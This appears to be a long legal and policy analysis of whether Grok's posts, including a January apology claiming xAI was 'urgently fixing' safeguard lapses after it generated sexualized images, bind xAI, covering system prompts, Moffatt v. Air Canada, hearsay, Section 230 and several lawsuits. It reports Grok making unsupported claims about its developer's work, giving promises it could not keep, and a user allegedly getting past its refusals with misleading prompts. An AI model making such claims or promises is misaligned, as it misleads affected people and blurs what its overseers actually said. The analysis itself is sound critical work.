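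Unlike this Alexa, Grok doesn't normally learn from its conversations, so xAI can't excuse Grok's mistakes as part of the learning. Grok was also talking about xAI's own repairs, which nobody was better placed to describe than xAI, whereas Amazon has no special knowledge of the weather outside someone's window.

*Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts that chatbots continually generate text their developers would probably disagree with, but points out that developers still train them to favor some content over other content. A developer might argue from this disagreement that its chatbot's output is not its own opinion or assertion, but the training is a reason not to treat the output as a stranger's words.

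xAI made a bolder version of that reply when it told the Privacy Commissioner of Canada that @grok was "in many ways" like any other user account. The July apology makes this hard to accept. xAI had used the account to speak for itself, and it does not write the instructions for ordinary users. Nor does the general warning on X's help page do much for xAI here, because a reader who knows that Grok gets facts wrong may still think that its "we" means the company.

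Courts have not yet settled whose speech it is when no single person chose the words, according to *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026). However, DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) reports that a German court refused to treat a chatbot as a third party in a dispute over a medical practice's website.

Apart from the law, the better argument is that xAI bears some responsibility, though it is limited. Critics can fairly blame xAI for not promptly telling the public whether the lapses were being fixed, and for not stopping Grok from writing as "we". They go too far if they cite Friday's reply as a confession by xAI, or accuse the company of breaking a promise that only Grok had made. By the same reasoning, xAI deserves no credit for Grok's apology.

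## What do developers tell their models, and the public, about speaking for them?

xAI once had an instruction telling Grok not to promise users any action. It deleted that instruction in July 2025, and there is no evidence that it was back in force when Grok wrote "urgently fixing". xAI has also given Grok precise rules for questions about subscription prices, stored memories and Musk's opinions, but the prompts known from May and December 2025 have no such rule for questions about what the company is doing when Grok goes wrong. OpenAI's published principles come closer to one, though they are general.

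### The deleted rule against promises

Late on July 7, 2025, an update to the software around @grok mistakenly added a set of outdated instructions to the prompt, and Grok began posting antisemitic material. xAI made the instructions public when it later explained the mistake, in a statement that the Dutch page *Groks instructies* reposts. One of them was "You must not make any promise of action to users", which meant that Grok could not, for example, promise to write a thread or change its account at a user's request.

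xAI blamed three other lines for the antisemitic posts, including one that told Grok to reply "just like a human". It nevertheless deleted the whole set, so the rule against promises went too. So did a line telling Grok to make clear when it was guessing, which might have been more useful in January.

xAI could have restored either rule later without the public knowing. SpaceXAI's GitHub page shows no update to the published prompts between November 18, 2025 and September 2026, so the company published no new instruction in response to the January posts. But the published prompts are not always the ones in use. Willison noticed in July 2025 that a line xAI blamed for the antisemitic posts had never appeared in its published prompts, and he called the company's manual process for publishing them inadequate.

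An unofficial archive, elifuzz's *grok*, has a copy of the chat assistant's prompt dated February 17, 2026. If the copy is genuine, xAI had probably changed Grok's instructions by then without updating the public version.

The deleted rule might not have prevented the January posts even if it had been in force. "Urgently fixing" and "xAI is reviewing" both describe work that is supposedly already under way, so a model could write them without promising to do anything itself. The February prompt leaves a similar gap. It tells Grok not to promise things it is "not capable of doing", which is a rule about Grok's abilities, while the January posts were about the work of xAI's staff.

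The deleted rule would also have suited another request users made that week. PiunikaWeb (2026) found hundreds of nearly identical posts telling @grok that it was not authorized to edit the user's photographs. Grok could not change anyone's account settings, so any promise to comply would have been worthless, and a user who believed it might have left the photographs up.

PiunikaWeb recommended three privacy settings instead. As it describes them, they control training, personalization and Grok's memory of conversations. None of them stops another user from editing a photograph, and Grok could not block the edits either.

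### Prices, memories and an unreleased model

xAI already knew how to stop Grok from guessing about company business, because it had done so for smaller matters. Volcengine's *Grok 系统提示词最新完整版* (2025) ("Latest complete version of Grok's system prompts") reproduces the prompts that xAI published in May 2025. The chat assistant's prompt told Grok that it did not know what subscriptions cost. When users asked, it was to send them to an official page, and "Do not make up any information on your own."

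xAI also told Grok never to confirm that it had changed or forgotten a memory, because a chatbot asked to forget something will readily say it has. Users could ask Grok to forget an earlier conversation, but they had to delete it themselves in the app. Similarly, "We're urgently fixing them" is the natural reply to a complaint, but its truth depends on what happens outside the conversation.

xAI also supplied a fact about its own plans. The prompt told Grok that a new version, Grok 3.5, was not available to anyone yet, and that it should not trust any website or X post claiming otherwise.

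The separate prompt for replies on X, published at the same time, had none of these rules. xAI used it to give Grok an analysis of the user's post, limit the reply to 750 characters and tell Grok to express uncertainty when unsure. xAI also wrote that the results in the analysis "are NOT your beliefs", so it had thought about how Grok's views differ from its search results, but it didn't mention in this prompt that Grok and xAI are different.

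Seven months later, the chat assistant's prompt seems to have changed little. elifuzz has a copy that appears to date from December 24, 2025, a week before the apology. It still directs questions about prices to official pages and contains nothing about incidents or promises.

### Why Grok looked up Musk's opinions

xAI did write one rule about Grok's relationship to the company, after Grok 4 came out in July 2025. Asked for its opinion on a controversial subject, the model sometimes searched X for Musk's. Willison recorded one such search, "from:elonmusk (Israel OR Palestine OR Hamas OR Gaza)". Nothing in Grok's official instructions told it to do this, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025).

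In the explanation Willison quotes, xAI said the model searched for its maker's opinion because it reasoned that, as an AI, it had none of its own. This is xAI's interpretation, though the recorded searches are consistent with it.

xAI responded by adding an instruction that Grok not base its answers on "any stated beliefs of past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". xAI treated this as a partial solution. The Decoder quotes a note in the updated prompt saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works".

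Grok had presented xAI's opinions as its own in July, and in January it presented its own guesses as xAI's. Both times it wrote as if it and xAI were one speaker, and as far as anyone knows, nobody had told it to. The new instruction addressed only the July problem, so Grok could follow it fully and still write "we've identified lapses".

xAI also instructed Grok that month not to search when users asked about Grok itself, and to "Trust your own knowledge and values" instead. It added the instruction because users had asked for Grok's surname, and the model, which had none, had searched the web and found a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". The instruction was sensible for questions about a surname but not for questions about a failure in Grok's safeguards, so it may have made things worse if it still applied to @grok in January.

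### What other developers publish

xAI is more open about its prompts than most of its competitors. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), from a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, credits xAI and Anthropic with publishing system prompts. It found no such transparency at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta. Outsiders therefore had no official text to check for what ChatGPT's or Gemini's standing instructions said about the company behind it. Anthropic also logs its changes, but its published prompts don't apply to businesses that build their own products on Claude.

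The October 27, 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes how its models should behave and which instructions they should follow when instructions conflict. OpenAI's instructions come first, then those of developers who build products on its models, then those of users. The document uses "authority" to mean the power to direct the model, not the power to speak for OpenAI. Its definition of the assistant, "the entity that the end user or developer interacts with", leaves open whom the assistant speaks for.

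OpenAI's ranking gives a model's own earlier messages no authority, so the model cannot treat them as instructions. A company could apply the same rule to facts. This would have helped Grok, because it could not have relied on its apology of a day or two earlier when it wrote "As noted" on Friday.

Later versions of the Model Spec address what a model can know more directly. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) announced on August 18 that the Spec had a new section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clearer guidance on false or unsupported premises. An October 29 revision made honesty and transparency one of the document's five central values, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026). A user who asks ChatGPT to promise that OpenAI will fix something assumes that ChatGPT can make promises for OpenAI. The guidance on unsupported premises should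 discourage ChatGPT from accepting that assumption, although a rule that mentioned company statements would be easier to train and test.

The warning X gives the public on its help page covers only accuracy. X could add a sentence such as "Grok's replies are not statements by xAI or X", which would help at least the people who read help pages.

### What would have worked in January, and at what cost

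xAI and X had several ways to prevent the confusion. The table shows how each would have affected Friday's reply to the user who had reported more images.

| Measure | What the user would have seen | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok declines to speak for the company | "I don't know what xAI is doing about this" | Grok may also refuse harmless requests, such as a parody of a press release |
| Grok links to a company statement | A link, if a statement existed | Somebody has to write the statement |
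| X labels generated replies | A note that nobody at xAI had approved the reply | The false claim stays up, and anyone quoting it can drop the label |
| Staff post from another account | The same reply, on an account with no history of company statements | Some @grok followers would miss real announcements |
| Staff give Grok approved facts | A dated sentence from xAI | Staff have to keep it accurate, and xAI has to answer for it |

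An instruction to decline would be the quickest to add, but not fully reliable. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* reports research finding that system prompts provide "weak guarantees of model behavior", because the effect of an instruction varies with its wording, the task and the length of the conversation. Grok's rule against sexual images of children had just failed, so there is little reason to expect a rule about pronouns to work every time. The instruction would still be worth adding because it should reduce the number of false announcements.

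In 2024, five US secretaries of state, the officials who oversee elections in many states, complained that Grok had repeated false election information for ten days before a correction came. X later changed Grok to promote a link to an official voting website. Fortune (2024) pointed out that the link did not address the misleading election images Grok could make. A link in January would likewise have left the image tool unchanged.

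The larger difficulty was that xAI had nothing to link to. The voting website already existed in 2024, but X Safety did not post its statement until January 3. Ars Technica notes that the statement came after nearly a week of backlash and did not apologize for how Grok worked. A link to it would at least have let readers see that it did not mention a fix.

Software would also have to recognize which posts need a link or a fixed notice. Mei and colleagues had an AI model do a similar task, sorting Grok's conversations. The model first put each conversation into a broad category, one of which was questions about the platform, and then assigned Grok a role. Its choice of role agreed with human readers' at 0.76 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is good enough for research, but software that accurate would still misjudge many posts on an account this busy.

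Grok may have written 4.4 million replies a week in August 2025. Suppose one in 1,000 concerned xAI's handling of a fault, and a filter caught 90% of those 4,400 replies and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest. (These three rates are invented.) The filter would flag 3,960 replies correctly and about 44,000 by mistake, so more than nine in ten notices would be unnecessary. An unnecessary link under a reply does little harm, but a notice that replaced the reply would deprive tens of thousands of people of an answer, so a link is the better choice for a filter like this.

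Staff could avoid much of the problem by focusing on the few replies that become news, as the apology did. In its July explanation, reproduced in *Groks instructies*, xAI said that technical staff monitor the account's behavior. Someone at xAI could have posted a correction under the apology in a minute.

An "AI-generated" label can help when nothing else identifies a post as machine-written. Mei and colleagues cite an experiment on a simulated social network in which participants recognized language models only about 42% of the time. But most people who read Grok's apology knew that Grok was a chatbot, so that label would have added little. They could not tell whether xAI had approved the apology. A label would have to show whether xAI had approved the post, and X's software would have to attach it, because a model that writes its own label can leave it out when a user asks for a different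 style.

A separate account for staff is the easiest measure to adopt, since xAI already had @xai, but it would not have changed what Grok wrote on Friday.

Approved facts in Grok's prompt would have helped the complaining user most. xAI had supplied facts this way for Grok 3.5, and could have used the same place in the prompt for a sentence such as "As of January 2, engineers are testing a block on edits that undress people", if that was true. The software should insert such a sentence into the reply word for word, since a model that paraphrases can turn "looking into" into "urgently fixing". The sentence would also be a company statement, with whatever legal risk that carries. That may be why a company under investigation would rather supply nothing.

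### Keeping Grok candid about xAI

Any rule about how a model discusses its developer can be used to hide the developer's failures. In February 2025, Grok briefly had an instruction to ignore sources that mentioned Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reports that xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed this and blamed an employee who had made the change without approval. The line about Grok 3.5 was similarly an instruction to disbelieve outside sources about xAI. It was harmless as long as its claim was true, but during a scandal xAI could use the same kind of line to have Grok deny accurate reporting.

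OpenAI's *Model Spec* of October 2025 lists protecting the company from "legal and reputational harm" among its goals. In March 2026, explaining its approach to the document, OpenAI pointed to a commitment never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. An instruction forbidding ChatGPT to discuss OpenAI's failures would serve that goal but break the commitment. An instruction not to guess at what OpenAI's staff are doing would be compatible with both.

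The same distinction would have worked for Grok. The image of the two girls was public, and so was the rule it broke, so Grok could discuss both as freely as any user could. What xAI's engineers were doing was not public. An instruction that kept the two apart might read:

> Discuss faults in Grok as openly as you would faults in another company's product. Do not write "we" for xAI or X. Do not describe what their staff know, plan or are doing unless a company statement or a news report supports it. Name that source. Earlier posts by Grok, and articles that rely on them, do not count. If you have no source, write that you do not know.

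The exclusion of Grok's earlier posts extends the July 2025 instruction, which had already told Grok not to base its opinions on the beliefs of "past Grok". Without the exclusion, Grok could have cited a guess from one of its own posts as news.

Under this instruction, Friday's reply could have been:

> Grok has published sexualized images of children, which its rules prohibit. I have no information from xAI about a fix. Please report the images to the FBI or the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

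This version keeps the useful parts of what Grok wrote: the admission that the images existed and the addresses for reporting them. It is less reassuring than "urgently fixing", but it would have better informed a woman deciding whether to take down her photographs.

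## Can a company be held in law to what its chatbot says?

A company can sometimes be held to what its chatbot says. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada pay a customer who had followed its chatbot's wrong advice. xAI's position is less clear, because no court is known to have ruled on anything Grok has written about the company. The people suing xAI object mainly to Grok's pictures, though some also complain about what Grok told them. Grok's posts about "lapses in safeguards" would be weak evidence against xAI, and lawyers have good reasons to leave them out.

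### The airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt needed to fly from Vancouver to Toronto after a grandmother's death. The chatbot on Air Canada's website told Moffatt that people who had already traveled could still claim the airline's reduced bereavement fare if they applied within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that gave the opposite rule. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time, but Air Canada refused the refund. An employee conceded by email that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

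Moffatt took the airline to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), tribunal member Christopher Rivers treated the case as negligent misrepresentation, the civil wrong of carelessly giving false information to someone who reasonably relies on it and suffers a loss as a result.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, and the airline was responsible for everything there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

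The airline also pointed out that Moffatt could have followed the link and found the correct rule. Rivers answered that a customer has no reason to know that one part of a company's website is accurate and another is not. He awarded Moffatt 650.88 Canadian dollars for the difference in fares, which came to 812.02 dollars with interest and tribunal fees.

Rivers treated the chatbot's answer like a wrong price on a web page, so he did not have to decide whether a chatbot can make a statement or act as anyone's agent. A German court has also refused to treat a chatbot as a third party, and the approach seems sensible for a company that uses a chatbot to explain its own rules to its customers. But the tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, and the same test gives a much less certain result for Grok's reply of January 2.

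| What the customer had to show | Air Canada's chatbot | Grok's "urgently fixing them" |
|---|---|---|
| The company owed a duty of care | Yes, Moffatt was its customer | Disputable, since anyone on X could read the reply |
| The information was untrue or misleading | Yes | Uncertain, since xAI says it was already investigating |
| The company was careless | Yes, it had not taken reasonable care over accuracy | Arguable, since nobody at xAI checked the reply |
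| The customer reasonably relied on it | Yes | Only if someone acted on it, despite X's warning that Grok makes mistakes |
| The customer lost something as a result | Yes, the difference in fares | Nobody is known to have claimed such a loss |

The requirements in the last two rows would be the hardest for anyone suing xAI to meet. A woman who left her photographs up because Grok had promised a fix might meet both if she could show that someone altered them afterwards. She would face a further problem in American law, because its nearest equivalent to the rule in *Moffatt* mostly covers financial losses.

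### What Grok told Ashley St. Clair

Ashley St. Clair, a writer and political strategist who has a son with Musk, says she did get a promise from Grok. She sued xAI in a New York state court on January 15, 2026, alleging that Grok made sexualized pictures of her for X users, including one from a photograph taken when she was 14 and fully dressed.

St. Clair complained, and she says Grok assured her that it would leave her pictures alone "in any future generations or responses" unless she explicitly consented, according to TheWrap's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Ex Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok-Generated Sexual Images*. She alleges that more images followed.

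Accounts differ on who made the promise. TheWrap and Baldocchi's *Defective by Design?*, a post on a law review's website, attribute it to Grok, but an Associated Press story in the San Mateo Daily Journal attributes it to "the platform". According to that story, the platform first told St. Clair that the images did not violate its policies, then promised not to allow pictures of her to be altered without her consent.

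The Associated Press version may combine two speakers. A ruling on whether posts break X's policies sounds like the work of X's moderators, but "future generations or responses" describes what a chatbot produces, which suggests that Grok made the promise. Readers of the Associated Press story would have had no reason to suspect that. A moderator at X may have had the power to keep the promise. If Grok made it, possibly nobody at either company knew about it, and Grok would not have remembered it when the next user asked for a picture.

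Baldocchi reports that the complaint moves straight from Grok's promise to the allegation that "Defendants retaliated against her" by cutting off her income from X and generating "multitudes more" sexualized images. The promise therefore helps to portray the defendants as acting in bad faith, because it suggests that they had been told she did not consent and carried on anyway. The press describes claims for emotional distress, public nuisance and a defective product, and she could win any of them without showing that Grok's promise was binding.

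That seems a wise choice, because American courts generally enforce a promise only if the other person gave something in return or reasonably relied on it and was harmed as a result. St. Clair gave nothing in return, and the harm she describes came from the images, not from anything she did because she believed Grok.

It would not have mattered that a machine wrote the promise. A 2000 federal law on electronic signatures recognizes contracts formed by "electronic agents", meaning programs that act without a person reviewing each step, as long as the program's action is legally attributable to the company. Online shops rely on this whenever their software accepts an order. But shops set up their software to accept orders, and there is no sign that xAI set up Grok to make agreements about people's photographs.

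Grok's promise is more useful as evidence of bad design. A chatbot that readily agrees to stop, but cannot carry the agreement over to its next run, will mislead the people who most need its help. The *Class Action Complaint* against xAI in California makes a related point without relying on any promise. It alleges that Grok was defective partly because xAI had not enabled it to delete its own posts when the person pictured asked it to.

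### Does asking Grok to stop mean accepting its terms?

On the day St. Clair sued xAI, the company sued her in federal court in Texas for breach of contract. In the passage TheWrap quotes, xAI argued that she accepted its terms of service when she signed up, and that those terms required her to bring any dispute in the federal court for northern Texas or the state courts of Tarrant County. It claimed more than $75,000 in damages.

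St. Clair called the countersuit "really just ridiculous". She told Fortune (2026) that the terms did not apply because she was suing over images made of her, not over her own use of the platform. In April her lawyers asked the Texas court to throw out xAI's suit as "jurisdictional bullying", according to Law360's *St. Clair v. X.AI Holdings Corp*.

Her reply is weak in one respect, because she did use Grok, if only to ask it to leave her alone. If terms of service bind everyone who messages a chatbot, a woman gives up her choice of court by asking Grok to stop undressing her, even though she is hardly shopping for a service. But ordinary contract law looks more at what people do on the screen than at why they do it, so the argument that the terms bind her is not absurd.

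So far the New York court has favored xAI on where the case should be heard. xAI moved St. Clair's suit from state to federal court almost immediately. Five days after she filed it, the judge asked why it should not go to Texas and denied her request for an immediate order against more images, according to Mealey's *Federal Judge Wants Transfer, Injunction Bids Explained After X.AI’s Removal* (2026). The judge also told xAI to explain why the court should not grant such an order later.

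By July the court had ordered the transfer. Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reports that the judge refused to pause it while St. Clair asked an appeals court to intervene, because she had not shown that her petition was likely to succeed. These rulings do not settle whether xAI is liable for the images or what legal weight Grok's promise carried.

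In August, a California judge took a different view of xAI's terms. In *Skaggs v. X.AI*, Austin Skaggs claims that Grok disclosed his private information. He had used it throughout 2025 and into 2026 to discuss his finances, health and business projects. xAI again asked for a transfer to Texas, but Judge Beth Labson Freeman refused because Skaggs had "lacked reasonably conspicuous notice" of the clause about where to sue, according to her order as quoted by PPC Land.

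xAI relied on two screens, which Eric Goldman's blog's *Grok’s TOS Formation Failed* describes in detail. On the sign-up page, the notice about the terms came below a line reading "Already have an account? Sign in". The judge thought that a new user would stop reading there, since the line was meant for other people. The notice was also in small light gray type on black, with links in white that barely stood out from it.

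The chat page was worse for xAI. The company claimed that the notice was "directly beneath the query box", but the judge found a lot of empty space between the box and the notice, which was at the bottom of the page. A reasonable user would not have noticed it, so typing a question there did not amount to accepting the terms.

This is the best available answer to the argument about St. Clair's pleas. Under *Skaggs*, using Grok binds a user to the terms only if the user had fair warning that it would. But the judge thought that people who choose to open an account and keep using it should expect some terms to apply, so a clearer screen could have led to the opposite result. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, writes that xAI could easily fix the problem and expects the company to appeal. The ruling also does not bind a court in Texas, and St. Clair may have seen different screens.

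It looks somewhat unfair for a company to hold users to terms in faint gray text when even its chatbot's plainest promises bind nobody. The law has a reason to treat the two differently, because people at xAI wrote and approved the terms, and nobody there approved Grok's promise. But that reason is easier to accept when the company has made the terms easy to see.

The dispute over where to sue also affects which law applies. The US Supreme Court held in *Atlantic Marine* (2013) that when a case is transferred under a valid clause about where to sue, the new court uses its own state's rules for choosing the law. A plaintiff sent to Texas may therefore be unable to rely on California statutes, including one that could be important in AI cases.

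### Could Grok's posts be used as evidence against xAI?

Suppose that a lawyer wants to show a jury Grok's post of January 2, "we've identified lapses in safeguards". Had a press officer at xAI written it, this would be simple. American courts generally exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside the trial and offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) makes an exception for an opposing party's own statements. For a company, these include:

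- statements by a person whom it authorized to speak on the subject,
- statements by an agent or employee about matters within the scope of the job, and
- statements that it has shown it adopts or believes.

The hearsay rule defines a statement as a person's assertion. Grok is not a person, so under that definition it makes no statements. The federal appeals court for California and neighboring states applied this reasoning to a simpler program in *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015). Google Earth had automatically placed a labeled marker on a map, and the court held that the marker was not hearsay because no person had made the assertion.

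This means the hearsay rule no longer keeps Grok's post out, but it also removes the usual reason for letting a company's admissions in, which is that a party can fairly be confronted with its own words. The lawyer would instead have to treat the post like a reading from an instrument and show that the process behind it produces accurate results. That is a reasonable requirement for mapping software, but meeting it would be nearly hopeless for Grok's account of work inside xAI, since Grok had no access to the staff's messages or records and contradicted itself the same day.

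An employee's post, even a careless one, would be much easier to use as evidence against xAI. On January 1 an xAI employee told a user that the team was "looking into further tightening our gaurdrails". If guardrails were part of that person's job, a court could admit the post against xAI whether or not the company had authorized anyone to talk to the public. The same rule covers what the companies told Canada's Privacy Commissioner.

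| Words | Who chose them | How they could become evidence | What they could help prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| "we've identified lapses in safeguards" | Grok | The lawyer shows that Grok's output on the subject is reliable | Very little about fault, perhaps something about notice |
| "looking into further tightening our gaurdrails" | An xAI employee | An employee's statement about the job | That some staff knew of the complaints by January 1 |
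| "We have implemented technological measures" | People writing for the company | The company's own statement | What the company told the public on January 14 |
| The companies became aware of the problem on December 28 | xAI and X Corp., in answer to a regulator | The companies' own statement | That both knew before any of Grok's January posts |

A lawyer could still argue that xAI adopted Grok's post by leaving it up. Courts sometimes treat silence as agreement when a party knew of a statement and would naturally have denied it if it were false. xAI had heard about the post from reporters, but its automatic reply to them was "Legacy Media Lies", which is hard to present as agreement. A judge might also give little weight to xAI's silence because its chatbot publishes millions of replies a week.

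A company might also be held to its chatbot's statements through apparent authority. Under this rule, a company can be bound by someone it never authorized if its own conduct led others reasonably to believe that the person acted for it. For example, a shop that puts a stranger behind its counter may have to honor the stranger's sales. xAI's conduct gives the argument some support, because it had used the @grok account in July 2025 to post its own apology, written as "we". But X warns users that Grok may be wrong, and most people know that it will answer anyone about anything.

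The rule of apparent authority also fits computer programs poorly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency* (2006), a summary of the law that judges often follow, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents. And the rule mainly concerns whether a dealing, such as a sale or a settlement, binds a company. Even if a reader could reasonably have believed that Grok spoke for xAI, that would not have given Grok any more information about the safeguards.

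A draft federal rule would make the test for reliability stricter. The federal judiciary published Rule 707 for public comment in August 2025. It covers machine-generated evidence that would count as expert testimony if a witness gave it. A court could admit such evidence without an expert only if it met the standard for experts, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Diagnosing a failure in complex software is typically a matter for an expert. Grok's diagnosis was an inference from public posts, so it would probably fail on the first requirement alone.

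### Fault or only notice?

The lawyer might offer the post for a more modest purpose, to show that xAI had notice. Many claims depend on when a company knew, or should have known, that its product was causing harm. Even if Grok was wrong about the lapses, the post would show that a warning had appeared on xAI's own account by Friday morning, January 2.

The timing could have mattered for Jane Doe, whose case began the class action. She posted her photograph on January 2 and found Grok's altered version the next day. If xAI had notice on Friday morning, it had at least some hours to act before Grok altered her picture.

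But a warning counts as notice only if somebody receives it. Nobody at xAI read Grok's replies before they appeared, and perhaps nobody read this one until reporters asked about it. The reporters' emails and the user reports that Grok was answering are better evidence of notice than the post. The best evidence is the companies' own account, in which they date their knowledge to December 28, so a lawyer has little reason to argue about what a chatbot's post can prove.

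Even the repairs xAI made would be of limited use in proving fault. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 bars evidence of later safety measures as proof of negligence or a defective design, so that companies are not afraid to fix things. The restrictions of January 8 therefore could not be used to show that Grok had been defective in December, although they could be used to show that a safer design was feasible if xAI disputed that.

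Lawyers and regulators seem to have made little use of Grok's confessions. The factual allegations in the *Class Action Complaint* include Grok's exchange with Jane Doe, but not the January 1 apology or the post about lapses. Canada's Privacy Commissioner mentions the apology, but had much better evidence in the companies' own risk assessments and their answers to the Commissioner's questions.

Grok's description of a failure also conflicts with what many of xAI's opponents want to prove. In January the attorneys general of 31 states, three territories and the District of Columbia wrote to xAI that Grok's ability to make sexualized images appeared to be "a feature, not a bug", according to the Washington State Attorney General's Office. Virginia makes the same accusation in its lawsuit: "Weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," as quoted in *States sue Musk companies over flood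 of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026). A lawyer arguing this to a jury would be unwise to begin with Grok's post that "we" had discovered some lapses and were hurrying to fix them, because it might help xAI's defense.

### Is Grok's output xAI's own creation?

Under Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996, an online service cannot be treated as the "publisher or speaker" of information that somebody else provided. If a user writes a libelous post on X, the injured person can sue the user but usually not X. The protection does not cover content the service itself helped to make, because the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it.

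Months before the January posts, the newsletter Spitfire News pointed out that Grok fits this scheme awkwardly. Its 2025 article *Is Grok liable for sexual harassment?* noted that Section 230 protects platforms from liability for what users post, then added, "But this is something Grok posted, and Grok is operated by X."

According to The Verge, St. Clair argues in her complaint that Section 230 does not protect xAI because "Material generated and published by Grok is xAI's own creation". She also argues that Grok was unreasonably dangerous as designed. Lawyers have used that kind of claim against other social media companies, in the hope that a court will see a complaint about the product rather than about someone's speech.

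xAI has told courts as well as regulators that users are the ones who make the images. In mid-2026 it sued Terry Harwood, a South Carolina man facing criminal charges of sexually exploiting minors, for breaking its terms of service. The Next Web's *xAI’s first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible* calls this the first known case by an AI company against a user over what its own system produced. According to xAI, Harwood used misleading prompts to get around Grok's safeguards after Grok had "refused to follow the prompts". These are allegations, and Harwood had not publicly responded. Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* quotes xAI's claim that he "manipulated Grok to create sexually explicit images of others".

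xAI could be right about Harwood and still be partly responsible for what Grok made, since two parties can contribute to the same content. Section 230's phrase "in whole or in part" expects that. The harder question is how much a service must contribute. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court held that a website loses protection when it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful. It does not lose protection merely by offering a neutral tool, such as a blank box to type in.

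A company defending a chatbot would argue that it is an elaborate version of a blank box that users fill in. This argument is most plausible when the user supplies the objectionable content, for instance by dictating a libel and asking Grok to repeat it. It is less plausible for an edited photograph, because the user typed a few words and the software drew a body that was not in the original picture.

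The January posts show the same range. The user who requested the apology determined that it would express regret, but did not supply the sentence about xAI's review. If someone had suffered a loss by relying on the words "urgently fixing" in Friday's post, xAI would struggle to argue that a user had supplied them.

Losing the protection of Section 230 would remove a defense for xAI, but it would not make Grok's words xAI's statement. The person suing would still have to show that xAI had committed some wrong.

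Swift (2026) pointed out in *Outcry over Grok images highlights key US legal question about AI* that, when the scandal broke, American courts had not decided whether a generative AI system creates content or only hosts it. One federal trial court has since moved toward treating it as a creator. In *Bouck v. Meta Platforms* (2026), the plaintiffs allege that Meta's own AI tools generated text and images used in unlawful advertisements on its services. The judge considered this a stronger argument than one in an earlier case, where Meta's tools had allegedly only adjusted the appearance of advertisements to attract more attention, and let the claims go ahead.

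The law firm Katten warns in its *Kattison Avenue Newsletter* (2026) against reading too much into this ruling. At that stage of a case, a judge assumes that the allegations are true and asks only whether they could support a claim. The ruling does not bind other courts, and an appeals court may disagree. Still, the facts alleged against xAI look stronger than those in *Bouck*, because an advertiser chooses to run an advertisement that Meta's tools helped write, while the @grok account publishes its replies without anyone deciding to.

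### California's law on blaming the AI

A California statute, Assembly Bill 316, now restricts arguments like Air Canada's that its chatbot was responsible for what it said. The statute took effect on January 1, 2026, the date on the widely shared copy of Grok's apology. A defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

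The law does not make companies liable for everything their systems do. A person suing must still prove each part of the claim, and a defendant can argue that it did not cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that other people were at fault.

xAI has mostly relied on that last argument. It has blamed "adversarial users" and, more recently, "bad actors", and has not been reported as telling a court that Grok acted alone. AB 316 would therefore leave its main defense intact. The law would matter more if someone sued over a reply like Friday's, because there is no wicked user to blame for a false reassurance that nobody requested. xAI would have to defend its own decision to let Grok write about the company unsupervised.

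### The class action and the states' lawsuits

The class action that Jane Doe began on January 23 now has four plaintiffs. Three used X and say Grok altered pictures of them in the first five days of January. The fourth alleges that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor, which were not shared on X, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*. They want to represent everyone in the United States whom Grok has shown in such images without consent. The original complaint's claims include defective design, negligence, public nuisance, defamation and the commercial use of people's likenesses, but none is for breaking a promise.

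On July 30, the judge allowed the plaintiffs to keep their names secret because he found their fears of harm and retaliation reasonable (Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*). KQED reported that summer that he had not yet decided whether to grant xAI's request to pause the case during related criminal proceedings, or whether to send the case to Texas.

The dispute over Texas is again about who agreed to what. xAI says that the three X users each clicked "Got it" twice on notices about updated terms and kept using their accounts through June. The users' lawyers reply that xAI has not produced a screenshot of either sign-up screen or shown which plaintiff saw which one. One of the three opened his account in March 2009, when the terms had no clause binding users to future changes. *Skaggs* may help the users a little, but it concerned Grok's own pages, and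 three judges in the same district have enforced X's choice-of-court clause. Goldman told KQED that X's choice of court is "a form of judge shopping", since the company's headquarters are in a different part of Texas.

The companies' statements matter most in the lawsuits that Virginia and Oregon filed on November 23, 2026. Both states accuse SpaceX, X, xAI and related companies of breaking consumer protection laws, which forbid businesses to mislead the public about what they sell. The states don't have to show that anyone made a contract with xAI. Virginia's Attorney General accuses the company of giving X's users in the state "false reassurances" about the safety of their data and images.

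According to Rankin, Virginia alleges that X made "false, deceptive or misleading" statements in January about changes meant to stop Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes, although users could still make such images through the separate app and website. Those statements came from people, and nothing in Rankin's account suggests that the state relies on "urgently fixing" or any other reply that Grok generated. Virginia also quotes Grok's published instructions, which told it to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage.

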